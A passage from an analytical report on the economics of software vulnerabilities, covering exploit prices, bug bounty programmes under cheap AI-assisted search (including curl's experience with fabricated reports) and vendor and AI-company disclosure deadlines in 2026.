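If exploits expired sooner and the best chains also became scarcer, the total price could move either way, but the price per month of working access would rise. Measuring that monthly price would take a series of actual contracts for the same target, with the same exclusivity and support terms, and a record of how long each exploit worked. Contract terms would be useful evidence even without the prices, because buyers who expect exploits to expire quickly would probably prefer smaller upfront payments and more money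 tied to continued access.

Data from after April 2026 come mostly from criminal forums. In May, *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (Positive Technologies, 2026) recorded an asking price of $80,000 for an exploit against Joomla, a program for running websites. The broker Zerodium had offered up to $100,000 for a Joomla exploit in 2019. These two figures do not show a trend, because a seller's asking price is not comparable to a broker's maximum offer.

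The Russian security company BI.ZONE studied forum advertisements from January to October 2026. Antipov (2026) reports in *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* that Microsoft products accounted for 32 per cent of the offers, WordPress for 15 per cent and Fortinet for 7 per cent. Sellers claimed in only a quarter of the advertisements that the exploit worked on current versions of the software. Some deals closed in under six hours, which leaves little time for testing. This trade differs from that in maintained exploit chains for phones, and the shares of offers don't show how prices were changing.

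The number of zero-days that attackers use each year gives an indirect check. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski et al., 2026) counted 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, within the range of 60 to 100 that had held for the previous four years. If exploits start to expire in a year instead of seven and buyers replace them, the count should eventually rise well above 100. But a rise would not prove that governments were buying more, because criminals who find their own flaws with AI would also add to the count.

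## What bug bounties pay for

A bug bounty pays for a private report that a vendor can act on. The report needs enough evidence to support a fix, as Pesoli and colleagues note, but the vendor has no use for the exclusivity and stealth that make an exploit valuable to a spy agency. Bounties can therefore be far lower than brokers' prices. Google paid XBOW $250,000 for its Chrome exploit chain while Crowdfense was advertising up to $1.5 million for one.

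The real difference was probably smaller, since brokers usually pay less than they advertise and would have wanted a more reliable chain. A broker would also not have let XBOW publish the work, and publication is good advertising for a security firm.

A finder can compare a broker's offer with a bounty by adjusting each for risk. Suppose a broker offers $100,000 for an exploit that would take $20,000 of work to make reliable, and the finder estimates a 50% chance of collecting the money before a patch arrives. The sale is then worth $30,000 on average, after subtracting the cost of the work. A $25,000 bounty may be the better deal if it comes quickly, carries no legal risk and brings public credit. Brokers make no offer for most minor flaws, so the vendor competes only with other bounty programmes and the finder's other uses of time.

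According to *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), the value of a bug report to the vendor depends on the chance that an attacker would have found the flaw before the vendor's own staff found and patched it. A report of a severe flaw is worth little if an engineer would have fixed it the next week. Cheap AI search makes both attackers and the vendor's staff more likely to find a flaw, so it could make a report worth more or less.

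### What rewards bought before AI

Early bounties looked like a bargain. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) compared three years of rewards for flaws in Chrome and Firefox. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 Chrome flaws, or $1,160 each on average, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 Firefox flaws, or $3,000 each. Outsiders working for rewards found about a quarter of the patched flaws listed in each browser's security advisories. Each programme cost less than $200,000 a year, which compared well with hiring full-time researchers.

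Google paid little for most flaws in Chrome and a great deal for a few, while Mozilla paid a fixed sum for flaws in Firefox. The chance of a large prize may have helped Google get more reports for its money, but the browsers also differed in design and in how many critical flaws they had. Few finders could have lived on rewards from either programme, since most recipients collected only one.

*Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) measured how the supply of reports responds to price. Using HackerOne records from 2014 to 2020, covering more than 50,000 valid reports, it estimated a price elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2 for the typical programme. Raising the reward by 10 per cent therefore brings only 1 to 2 per cent more valid reports. At an elasticity of 0.2, a programme that gets four valid reports a month at $800 each would get about 4.6 if it doubled the reward. It would pay the higher reward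 for every report, so each additional one would cost about $7,000.

Sridhar and Ng conclude that many finders work for experience, reputation or altruism, and that companies with little money can still benefit from a bounty. Ng worked at HackerOne, which sells bounty programmes to such companies. Their estimate of how strongly finders respond to price is probably too low, as they acknowledge, because they could not account for how severe the flaws were. HackerOne's managers told them that the best finders respond to price but beginners hardly do.

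A later change at Google supports the managers' view. In July 2024 the company raised its top reward for flaws in its most sensitive services from $31,337 to $101,010. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from Google, compares the 18 months before the change with the six months after it. The elasticity was 0.21 for all flaws together, close to the HackerOne figure, but 7.24 for flaws in the top tier, where reports rose from one every three months to more than three a month.

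That figure rests on about 26 flaws, with a margin of error from 2.2 to 32. Google launched a separate programme for its cloud services in October 2024, which may have drawn some of the extra attention. Still, the money looks well spent. The average reward for a top-tier flaw rose from about $7,400 to $16,600, so each additional top-tier flaw cost Google roughly $17,600. Some of these additional flaws came from regular participants who turned to harder targets, and others from a small group of very productive newcomers. Higher rewards seem to affect what skilled people look for much more than the total number of reports.

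These studies mostly count the rewards paid and leave out the cost of reviewing reports. Sridhar and Ng mention an earlier estimate that an average public programme cost $85,000 a year and uncovered 156 distinct flaws, or about $545 per flaw. The estimate excluded platform fees, management and the staff time spent sifting reports. Leaving out sifting time mattered less when a plausible report took hours to write, which limited how many were submitted.

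### When a report costs almost nothing to write

A finder who cares only about money will submit a report if the chance of a reward, multiplied by the reward, exceeds the cost of submitting. If the reward is $1,000 and each report takes $200 worth of work, a finding is worth submitting only if it has at least a 20 per cent chance of earning the reward. If a model cuts the cost to $1, a one-in-a-thousand chance is enough. The finder then no longer has a financial reason to check the work, so the vendor has to check it.

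Stenberg quotes an example from the security company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000 in engineers' time. Each finding cost about 9 cents to produce and would cost about $36 to review. Contrast Security sells an alternative way of finding flaws, but its estimate is based only on an ordinary wage and a short review.

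Duplicates make the imbalance worse. A programme usually pays only for the first valid report of a flaw, but somebody has to read the others to find out that they are duplicates. This happened on a small scale in 2020, when the pandemic left many security researchers without work. Zrahia, Gandal and colleagues, in *The Simple Economics of an External Shock*, found a large increase in submissions and new researchers at Bugcrowd. Valid duplicates grew disproportionately, which reduced what a finder could expect to earn from good work. AI similarly increases the supply of reports, and it also leads many finders to the same flaws.

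A hypothetical programme pays $1,000 for each new flaw, which is worth $3,000 to the vendor, and an engineer paid $100 an hour spends two hours on every report. The same reward that makes sense when most reports are valid loses money when fewer than one in ten describes a new flaw.

| Per month | Before cheap search | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 40 | 200 |
| New flaws confirmed | 8 | 12 |
| Value of those flaws | $24,000 | $36,000 |
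| Rewards | $8,000 | $12,000 |
| Cost of reading | $8,000 | $40,000 |
| Gain or loss | +$8,000 | −$16,000 |

The programme finds 50% more flaws than before but loses money. Even with no reward, the vendor would lose $4,000 a month if the same 200 reports kept coming. At the old reward, the programme could break even if the vendor cut the reading time to 72 minutes a report. Each flaw might also be worth more than before because attackers have the same tools, and the programme would pay for itself if that value rose above about $4,330.

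### curl with and without a reward

The curl project ran a bug bounty from April 2019 to 31 January 2026, according to Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*. During 2025 the project received more than twice as many reports as in earlier years, many of them fabricated by AI. One report that Stenberg has shown to audiences described a nonexistent function, a crash that never happened and an invented debugging session. According to the project's new policy, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the reward gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

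At first, ending the reward seemed to work. Stenberg wrote that the flow of reports had "dried out substantially". But the project had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, and he suspected that some submitters had not found the new location. GitHub's reporting system proved unsuitable, so curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying for reports.

Reports then resumed, and this time most were good. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) reported that the rate in April was about double that of 2025, with a report arriving every 20 hours on average. Between 15 and 16 per cent described real vulnerabilities, as high a share as before the AI flood, and many others identified ordinary bugs. In April Stenberg expected curl to publish nearly 50 vulnerabilities during the year, but by November it had confirmed 81.

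The maintainers could not keep up and closed the project to vulnerability reports for all of July. Companies with paid support contracts kept their service during the break, but Stenberg (2026) noted that no new customers signed up. He took this to mean that commercial users were not worried. They may also have expected to get the fixes free in August. On 2 September the project announced ten vulnerabilities, and by early October another 22 were waiting for the next release.

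Good reports returned to curl after it stopped offering a reward, but that isn't evidence that removing the reward improved them. When asked what had changed in March, Stenberg replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Better models would probably have improved paid reports too, though a reward might have kept the worthless ones coming.

Companies were also still paying for the search. Most of the reports waiting in early September came from AISLE, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] September 5, 2026*. In June, an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on curl, in some form of cooperation with OpenAI, and reported 22 issues, one of which had been confirmed as a vulnerability by the end of the following week. A researcher at Anthropic found the most serious flaw of the autumn, which could in rare conditions let a malicious server run code on a user's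 machine. An obscure library offers such companies little publicity, so its maintainers cannot assume that anyone will search it for free.

A high count also doesn't mean that the effort went where curl needed it. In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 (80 per cent) as ordinary bugs. They had classed about 43 per cent of the reports received earlier in the year that way, but had since raised their standard for calling something a vulnerability. More than 90 per cent of all submissions in recent years have fallen below high severity. Money probably matters less for these minor flaws than for hard ones, where Google's reward increase had its largest effect. Stenberg acknowledged in 2025 that even a lower reward would put off some highly skilled researchers.

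### How other programmes responded

Google, by contrast, paid a record total of more than $17 million in rewards in 2025, over 40 per cent more than in 2024, Pesoli and colleagues report. It later changed the Android and Chrome programmes to direct rewards and bonuses towards the most valuable kinds of report. A company with the resources to read every report has good reason to do this, since its staff and their models can find the easy flaws themselves.

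Most platforms and smaller programmes tried to limit submissions. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) collects the new rules and reports that Bugcrowd's queue more than quadrupled in three weeks.

| Programme or platform | Rule | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Sherlock | No payment until a researcher has enough valid reports, in number and as a share of the total | July 2023 |
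| Immunefi | One report a day for new researchers until one earns a reward | October 2025 |
| Node.js, on HackerOne | No reports from new researchers without a track record | February 2026 |
| Bugcrowd | Permanent bans for submitting low-effort reports in bulk | March 2026 |
| GitHub | A working demonstration of every reported flaw | May 2026 |
| Cantina | A deposit with each report, which the platform keeps if the report is spam | 2026 |

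Sherlock's rule predates the surge in AI-generated reports, so some platforms were already struggling with worthless submissions. AI has spread the problem to nearly everyone who offers a public reward.

### A model of submission rules

Rules like these discourage some good reports along with the bad. Oyama and colleagues built a model to find out when a vendor gains from such rules. In the model, researchers and attackers race to find the same severe flaws. Each side's chance of winning depends on how hard it searches compared with its rivals, and the vendor pays only the researcher who finds the flaw first. The model treats all the rules together as a single cost of taking part, and researchers join until their expected gain only just covers it. Attackers don't bear this cost because they never submit reports.

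The vendor's cost, apart from terms that the rules do not affect, is

cost = K × (A × damage + R × reward) + β × search effort

Here K is the chance that the released software contains a severe flaw. A measures how often attackers find it first, and R measures how often researchers do. The last term is the cost of handling reports, which Oyama and colleagues assume is proportional to the researchers' total search effort, with β as the cost per unit of effort.

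In the main example, stricter rules cut the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. Attackers then win more of the races to find bugs, which raises the vendor's cost by 1.18 units. The vendor also has fewer reports to handle, which saves 5.58β units, where β scales the cost of handling reports. The vendor's cost therefore changes by 1.18 − 5.58β, so the rules help only if β is above 0.21. That threshold falls to 0.12 when a successful attack does a third as much damage, and rises to 0.85 when it does over three times as much. Strict rules are therefore most likely to hurt the vendors that lose the most from a successful attack.

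A platform could easily miss the harm, because researchers' success rates improve while the software becomes less safe. The researchers who remain have fewer rivals and search harder, so each one's chance of finding a given flaw first rises from 1.7 to 2.3 per cent.

These numbers are in the model's own units, and a company's accounts don't show β. The result also assumes that the vendor leaves its reward unchanged. In the main example, a vendor that adjusts its reward gains nothing from the rules, because it can get fewer reports by paying less. The model's largest omission, which Oyama and colleagues admit, is worthless reports. The platforms wrote their rules to keep those out, so the model omits the rules' main benefit and probably understates the value of rules that target spam well. Its result is more persuasive for rules that burden everyone equally.

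Oyama and colleagues also offer a test that a vendor can apply to its own records. A rule has helped if it saved more than the fall in valid severe reports multiplied by the damage from one successful attack. Suppose a rule saves $60,000 a year and the vendor receives three fewer valid severe reports. If each attack would cost $15,000, the added damage is at most $45,000, so the rule has helped. If each would cost $1 million, the test is inconclusive, because attackers might have found all three of the unreported flaws or none.

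### Honest newcomers

These rules most affect people who have a real finding but no reputation. Such people are an important source of reports. Stenberg says most of curl's reports come from people who have never submitted anything to the project before, and newcomers accounted for part of the rise in serious flaws reported at Google.

Deposits do the least damage if platforms refund them fairly. Suppose a platform adds a $50 deposit to the earlier example of a $1,000 reward and a $1 submission cost. A spammer who loses the deposit on every rejected report needs about a 5 per cent chance of success to break even, up from 0.1 per cent without the deposit. An honest newcomer who expects to lose it on only one rejection in ten needs 0.6 per cent. But $50 means more to a student than to a company, and over a quarter of HackerOne's researchers were full-time students when Sridhar and Ng wrote.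 Someone without a bank account may be unable to pay at all. Newcomers also have to trust hurried reviewers to recognise honest mistakes.

Limits based on reputation vary more in how much they burden newcomers. A limit of one report a day hardly affects someone who has found a single flaw, and it stops a new account from sending hundreds, although a determined spammer can open more accounts. Node.js's complete bar is much harsher, because a beginner has to earn a record elsewhere first, and if every other programme adopted the same rule, there would be nowhere to earn it.

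Sridhar and Ng report that public programmes attract 3.5 times as many researchers as private, invitation-only ones, but about ten times as many invalid reports. Private programmes therefore receive far fewer invalid reports per researcher. They suit a company that already knows which specialists it wants, but they exclude outsiders who happen to notice a flaw the specialists missed. Those outsiders need at least an unpaid way to report it.

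Requiring a working demonstration filters out invented flaws, whoever reports them. The requirement fails when the demonstration would itself be an attack. Oyama and colleagues recount that the security firm GitGuardian reported leaked private keys to bounty programmes, and that reviewers closed the reports without a reward because GitGuardian had not proved that the keys could be exploited. To prove it, GitGuardian would have had to use the keys against a live system.

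Paying for fixes rewards work that vendors need more than another report. Stenberg asks finders to include a patch, and considers even one that is 80 per cent complete valuable. But paying only for fixes would exclude people who can recognise a flaw but don't know the program well enough to repair it. Models make patches easier to write, but they could also produce many plausible patches that maintainers would have to review. Anthropic's scanner supplied patches with many of its curl findings, and more often than not the maintainers still had to work out the fix themselves. Paying part of the reward for a confirmed flaw and the rest for a patch that the maintainers accept would still reward finders who can't write patches.

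A vendor can also search its own code first, which reduces the flood of reports without excluding anyone. In *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, a model of the zero-day market that HackerOne built with researchers from MIT and Harvard, supporting better discovery tools reduced attackers' stocks of flaws more efficiently than raising bounties did. AI scans of curl had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes by May 2026. Nobody could report those bugs again, and a vendor that fixes the easily found bugs this way can save its rewards for the flaws its own tools miss.

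## How long a reported flaw should stay secret

A vendor that receives a private report needs time to write and release a fix. Until it does, anyone else who knows about the flaw can use it against people who don't know they are exposed. Larkspur's maintainers took 57 days, and the broker's customer could break into phones throughout that time. If the second researcher had published the flaw on day 30, any criminal could have used it for the remaining 27 days, although a few users might have protected themselves by deleting the app.

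Earlier publication therefore helps users mainly if it speeds up the fix. If the fix takes 57 days regardless, a shorter embargo mostly lets more attackers learn of the flaw before it is fixed. The dispute over deadlines is largely about how much faster vendors can work and whether a deadline makes them do so.

### What a deadline changes

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) modelled how long a flaw should stay secret in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*. In their model, a public body sets the period of secrecy, and the vendor then decides when to release a patch. Fast repair costs the vendor money, while most of the damage from attacks falls on users, so the vendor typically patches later than is best for society. A deadline gives the vendor a reason to patch sooner, because publishing an unpatched flaw increases the damage, including the part the vendor bears.

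Suppose, using invented numbers, that fixing a flaw in t days costs $9 million divided by t, or $150,000 for a 60-day fix and $300,000 for a 30-day fix. Attacks cause $10,000 of damage a day while the flaw is secret and $40,000 a day once it is public. The vendor bears a quarter of the damage, for example through lost customers, and picks the fix date that minimizes its own total cost.

| Publication | Fix released | Cost of the fix | Damage before the fix | Total |
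|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the fix is ready | Day 60 | $150,000 | $600,000 | $750,000 |
| Day 45 | Day 45 | $200,000 | $450,000 | $650,000 |
| Day 30 | Day 30 | $300,000 | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| Day 10 | Day 30 | $300,000 | $900,000 | $1,200,000 |

A 30-day deadline gives the lowest total. A 10-day deadline is worse than none, because finishing the fix before day 30 is still too expensive for the vendor, so the flaw is public for 20 days before users get a fix. If AI halved the cost of repair, the best deadline in this example would drop from 30 days to 21.

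*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) used records from CERT and SecurityFocus to test whether vendors respond to disclosure. It found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, a vendor with a 2 per cent chance of releasing a patch on any given day would go to about 5 per cent, which cuts the average wait from 50 days to 20. The study covers flaws from the early 2000s and measures what vendors did after publication, not what they do when they expect it.

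Project Zero, Google's team of zero-day hunters, threatens to publish a flaw if the vendor doesn't fix it within 90 days. Before the team existed, its researchers had let vendors choose the date for over a decade, and many fixes took more than six months, according to Project Zero (2019). From February 2015 to July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws (84.5 per cent) within the 90-day deadline and another 238 within a 14-day extension. There was no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from vendors generally getting better at releasing updates.

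A shorter deadline helps with the flaws that vendors hurry to fix and does harm with those they don't fix in time. Suppose vendors would fix every flaw on day 60 under a long deadline. Under a 30-day deadline, they fix some by day 30 and the rest still on day 60, after a month in public. The shorter deadline then reduces the total harm only if

p × (daily harm from secret attacks) / (daily harm once public) > share of fixes that miss the deadline

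where p is the chance that an attacker already has the flaw. If p is 50 per cent and publication doubles the daily harm, the left side is 25 per cent, so the shorter deadline helps as long as fewer than a quarter of the fixes are late. If p is 10 per cent and publication multiplies the harm by ten, the left side is 1 per cent, and even one late fix in fifty is too many. Bilge and Dumitras found far larger jumps in the number of attacks after disclosure, though a secret attack on a dissident's phone may do more harm than thousands of clumsy attempts on strangers.

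### The rules at the end of 2026

From 2021, Project Zero followed a rule called 90+30. If the vendor released a fix within 90 days, the team published the details 30 days after the fix. Otherwise, it published them on day 90. A vendor that was close to finishing a fix could ask for 14 more days.

In July 2025 Google's Project Zero began to announce the vendor, the product and the disclosure deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. Willis (2025), a member of the team, explains that a chip maker may have a fix ready before the phone makers who use the chip have added it to their own products, a delay he calls the "upstream patch gap". With the notice, phone makers know to ask about the fix. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, liked the added pressure but worried that notices without a severity rating would cause panic. He also pointed out that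 Google benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products.

The notices also expose Google's own delays. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* shows that by 3 November 2026, six flaws reported that year were past their deadline and still unfixed, five of them in Google's Pixel phones or Android. Willis expected that the notices would not help attackers, because they contain no technical details. That is less certain when AI makes it cheap to search for flaws, since attackers can learn from a notice which product has at least one serious flaw to find.

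On 13 November 2026 Project Zero replaced 90+30 with a simpler rule, "Full 90". It now publishes the details 90 days after the report, whether or not a fix exists. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, gives the team's workload as one reason for the change. The team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and can no longer negotiate with vendors over whether each one counts as fixed.

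The new rule also rewards early fixes. If a vendor releases a fix on day 10, its users now have 80 days to install the update before the details come out, up from 30. Project Zero still makes exceptions. It waits only seven days to publish flaws that attackers are already using, and it can delay publication when that would prevent very widespread harm. It has granted such delays five times in 12 years, according to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. In one case it kept Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in computer processors, secret for 216 days.

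Anthropic announced its own cut three days later. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the wait before publication from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for all others, starting with reports it sends from 1 January 2027. Maintainers who are making progress can get another 14 days. Once a patch exists, the company generally waits 30 more days before publishing full technical details. Nobody can fix flaws in critical infrastructure or shared technical standards in a month, so Anthropic will negotiate a date for those.

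The new deadlines do not cover findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from Anthropic's free scanning service. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, notes that the company did not name a deadline for them. This gap could be large because by November Anthropic had sent maintainers 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without an outside firm checking them, though its own staff may have reviewed some.

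OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no dates for publishing flaws. The company usually publishes only with the maintainer's consent, but may publish without it if attackers are using the flaw, the maintainer doesn't respond or act, or the public interest requires it. OpenAI explained in June 2025 that its models would find more complex bugs, which could take longer to fix properly. Anthropic expects models to shorten repairs because they can help write the fixes, though both companies could be right about different flaws.

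Linux goes furthest in reducing secrecy by treating any bug found with a language model as public. This leaves almost no embargo and lets developers discuss the repair openly.

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to tell a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency about a flaw in their products within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using it (*Policy Pulse*, July 2026). A fuller notice is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These reports don't go to the public, and the Act sets no date for publishing the flaw. The Act also concentrates details of unfixed flaws in one reporting system, which would make it an attractive target for spies.

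Applying these rules to Larkspur's flaw, with a fix on day 57, shows how far apart they are.

| Rule | When full details become public | Compared with the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | Day 87 | 30 days after |
| Project Zero, from November 2026 | Day 90 | 33 days after |
| Project Zero, from February 2027 | Day 60 | 3 days after |
| Project Zero, from January 2028 | Day 30 | 27 days before |
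| Anthropic, until the end of 2026 | Day 102 | 45 days after |
| Anthropic, from January 2027, serious flaw | Day 30, or day 44 with an extension | 27 or 13 days before |
| OpenAI | When the maintainers agree | Usually after |

### Proving a finding without revealing it

While flaws stay secret, outsiders cannot check a company's claim to have found thousands of them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* describes how the company addresses this with hash commitments. For each finding, Anthropic writes a document with the project's name, the flaw's location, a description and instructions for reproducing it. It then runs the document through SHA-3-512, a public function that turns any file into a 128-character string called a hash, and publishes only the hash.

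Changing a single letter of the document produces a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to work out a document from its hash or to write a second document with the same hash. When the disclosure period ends, Anthropic publishes the document. Anyone can then run it through the same function, and if the result matches the earlier hash, Anthropic has not altered the document since computing that hash.

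A hash commitment to a short, predictable document would be unsafe. If the document read only "Larkspur, memory error in captions", an attacker could hash likely phrases until one matched the commitment. Anthropic's documents also contain an exact creation time, a long technical description and a separate hash of the file that demonstrates the flaw, and an attacker would have to guess all of this exactly.

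A matching hash doesn't prove that the flaw is real or that Anthropic found it first. The ledger's dates don't prove when the hash was listed either, because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the listing. Only someone who saved a copy of the ledger can prove when a hash appeared.

The ledger, which had 7,349 entries by 2 November, also lets outsiders check whether Anthropic keeps to its deadlines. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity counted ten unpublished findings that had passed the 90-day limit within about three weeks of the ledger's launch, and 168 more that would reach it within a month. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity reports were still overdue, and gave their maintainers 30 more days.

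Waiting may have protected users if the maintainers had no fix. But a deadline speeds up repairs only if vendors believe the finder will publish. Maintainers who saw Anthropic let its own 90-day limit pass without publishing have less reason to believe a 30-day one.

### Is 90 days obsolete?

When Google (2015) defended its 90-day deadline, Yahoo used the same one, CERT's was shorter, and the Zero Day Initiative's was longer. In May 2026, Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at the internet company Cloudflare, argued in an essay that none of the assumptions behind the 90-day deadline still held. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* summarises his argument that other people have probably found the flaw too, attackers can build exploits in minutes, and the vendor no longer has a head start. Anand wants vendors to fix critical flaws immediately and researchers to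 press for shorter deadlines.

Other people may already know about a reported flaw. In April 2026, Anand reported a flaw that let people buy goods from an online shop for free, and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. He asks how many others had found it and kept quiet. Eleven reports in six weeks is about one every four days, so this flaw would not have stayed secret for even 30 days. But it was easy to exploit and on a public website, so one would expect many people to find it.

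For harder flaws, the benefit of a shorter embargo depends on the rediscovery rate. At Ablon's rate of 5.7 per cent a year, cutting the embargo from 90 days to 30 lowers the chance that someone else finds a given flaw during it from 1.4 per cent to 0.5 per cent. At 44 per cent a year, the same cut lowers the chance from 13 per cent to 5 per cent. Silvanovich and Anthropic both describe a growing risk of rediscovery but don't give a rate. Garrity found flaws on Anthropic's ledger that maintainers seemed to have patched before Anthropic reported them, which is consistent with a growing risk.

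Anand used a language model to turn a published patch for React, a popular tool for building websites, into a working exploit in 30 minutes. The exploit could only crash a test application on his own machine. His result mainly concerns the period after a fix is published, so it counts against the extra month that Anthropic still allows between a patch and full details. Silvanovich dropped such a delay because it gives users a false sense of secrecy.

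Fast exploitation also makes each day of an embargo more dangerous, because an attacker who finds the flaw can use it almost immediately. But it makes publishing an unfixed flaw more dangerous too. In 2019, Project Zero argued that publishing a few unfixed flaws hardly helped attackers, because turning a report into a practical attack took a lot more work. That argument is weaker now that a model can do much of the work. Silvanovich accepts that cutting the deadline all at once could expose unfixed flaws to attackers, which is one reason the team is reducing it in stages.

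Project Zero's records for 2026 suggest that most vendors are far from ready for a 30-day deadline, even though models can help them write patches faster. For each time limit, the table counts only reports that were old enough by 3 November to show whether the vendor had met it.

| Limit | Reports at least that old | Fixed within the limit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 84 | 18 | 21% |
| 60 days | 74 | 32 | 43% |
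| 90 days | 46 | 37 | 80% |

If vendors kept to this pace under a 30-day deadline, Project Zero would publish about four in five flaws before a fix existed. The share fixed within 90 days is no higher than the 84.5 per cent of the previous decade, so AI had not yet made these vendors more punctual. The sample is small, though, and Apple received many of the reports.

Vendors would probably fix flaws faster with a shorter deadline, because they had 90 days and little reason to finish in 30. Some of the delay came from release schedules. Apple fixed eight of the flaws on a single day in October, and Samsung's phone division fixed five on another. Such companies could release updates more often if they were willing to pay for it. The volunteers behind FreeType, which draws text on screens, fixed each of four flaws within four days. The chip designer Imagination took 84 to 101 days to fix each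 of its four, and its customers then had to build the fixes into their own products.

The first two of Anand's points support a shorter deadline for any flaw that common models can find. The repair times are a reason to shorten the deadline gradually, as Project Zero is doing, and to check at each stage how many fixes miss it.

### Copy Fail and Dirty Frag

Two Linux flaws that became public within eight days of each other show the limits of any deadline. On 29 April 2026, the security company Xint published Copy Fail, a flaw that let an ordinary user take complete control of nearly any Linux system released since 2017. A researcher had noticed something suspicious in how the kernel handles encryption, and an AI scan then found the flaw in about an hour. Xint published it deliberately, without breaking an embargo. The kernel's developers fixed the main source code, and administrators could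 also protect a machine by switching off one component. The Decoder reports that within days, Iranian attackers were using Copy Fail to take over servers.

The second case, Dirty Frag, was a pair of related flaws that gave an attacker the same control. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim reported them to the kernel's security team at the end of April and submitted patches in public. On 7 May he agreed on a five-day embargo with the Linux distributions (the companies and projects that package Linux for users). Within hours, an unrelated third party published details of how to exploit one of the flaws. Kim consulted the distributions and then published everything. No distribution had an update ready, and the workaround for Copy Fail did not stop the new attack. Microsoft detected attacks within 24 hours.

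The Decoder attributes the broken embargo to independent discovery, which is plausible because Copy Fail had just shown what kind of mistake to look for. But the third party could also have learned about the flaw from Kim's public patches. In that case, Dirty Frag is evidence that patches reveal flaws, not that several people find the same ones independently.

Whichever explanation is right, it made no difference whether the usual deadline was 30 days or 90. The distributions needed an earlier warning, because they started preparing updates only after the patches were public. Telling them in April would have given them about a week, but many more people would have known about the flaw. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with affected third parties because it has seen such arrangements increase the risk of leaks and slow down patches.

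Under Linux's rule for AI-found bugs, nobody pretends the bugs are secret, but users still have to wait for their distribution's update. Kernel developers took between 7 and 31 days to fix each of five flaws reported in 2026 on Project Zero's list, which is quick for that list. Project Zero does not know when any of the five fixes first reached a user's device.

### A thousand reports for one project

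Deadlines rest on the assumption that a vendor can fix a flaw sooner by giving it priority. This assumption fails when a project receives more reports than it can handle, because prioritizing one flaw delays the fix for another. Stanley (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, writes that his open-source projects face a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from people using language models. He adds that maintainers also use models to write fixes and advisories.

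Suppose an AI company finds 1,000 flaws in a program whose maintainers can fix ten a week. If it reports them all at once with a 90-day deadline, the maintainers fix about 129 in time, and the other 871 become public without a fix. With a 30-day deadline, they fix about 43. Neither deadline is long enough, because the maintainers need almost two years to fix all 1,000.

The company could instead send ten reports a week, starting with the most serious, and keep the rest secret. Other people might find some of the waiting flaws. If the chance of that is 5.7 per cent a year for each flaw, others will find about 54 of the 1,000 before the maintainers reach them. At 44 per cent a year, they will find about 400. Even at the higher rate, fewer flaws are exposed than if the company publishes 871 at once, and some of the people who find them will be honest.

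Batching creates its own problems. Maintainers who see only ten flaws at a time can't tell that rewriting one old component would remove fifty. The company's list of unreported flaws also becomes a target for thieves, and users can't know how many flaws it contains. Giving maintainers a summary of the whole list by component at the start would solve the first problem without overwhelming them with reports.

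Anthropic already spaces out its large batches of vulnerability reports and includes patches where it can. More people to fix the flaws would help more than any schedule. *Policy Pulse* reports that in June 2026 about 20 organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, launched Akrites, a shared response team for critical open-source projects.

### Who bears the risk

| Rule | Main advantage | Who bears the risk |
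|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline | Predictable and hard to negotiate away | Users of software whose maintainers are slow or overloaded |
| Severity tiers | The worst flaws get attention first | Users affected by a flaw that someone wrongly rated as minor |
| Batching | Maintainers can keep up | Users exposed to flaws the finder has not yet reported |
| Deadline tied to repair capacity | Few flaws become public without a fix | Users of vendors that choose to stay slow |

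Fixed deadlines suit large companies, which can hire people and release updates more often. Such deadlines can also distort priorities. Vendors told Project Zero that a very short deadline would make them fix the flaws it reported before more serious ones reported by others, and that some vendors might stop trying to meet the deadline.

Project Zero rejects setting disclosure deadlines by severity because a flaw's severity does not affect how likely attackers are to find it, only how much damage they can do. Severity alone also doesn't show which deadline is better, because a severe flaw does more harm both while it stays secret and if it becomes public before a fix. Severity tiers make more sense for deciding which flaws to fix first. If a maintainer can fix only ten of a hundred flaws this month, a common deadline doesn't help them choose which ten.

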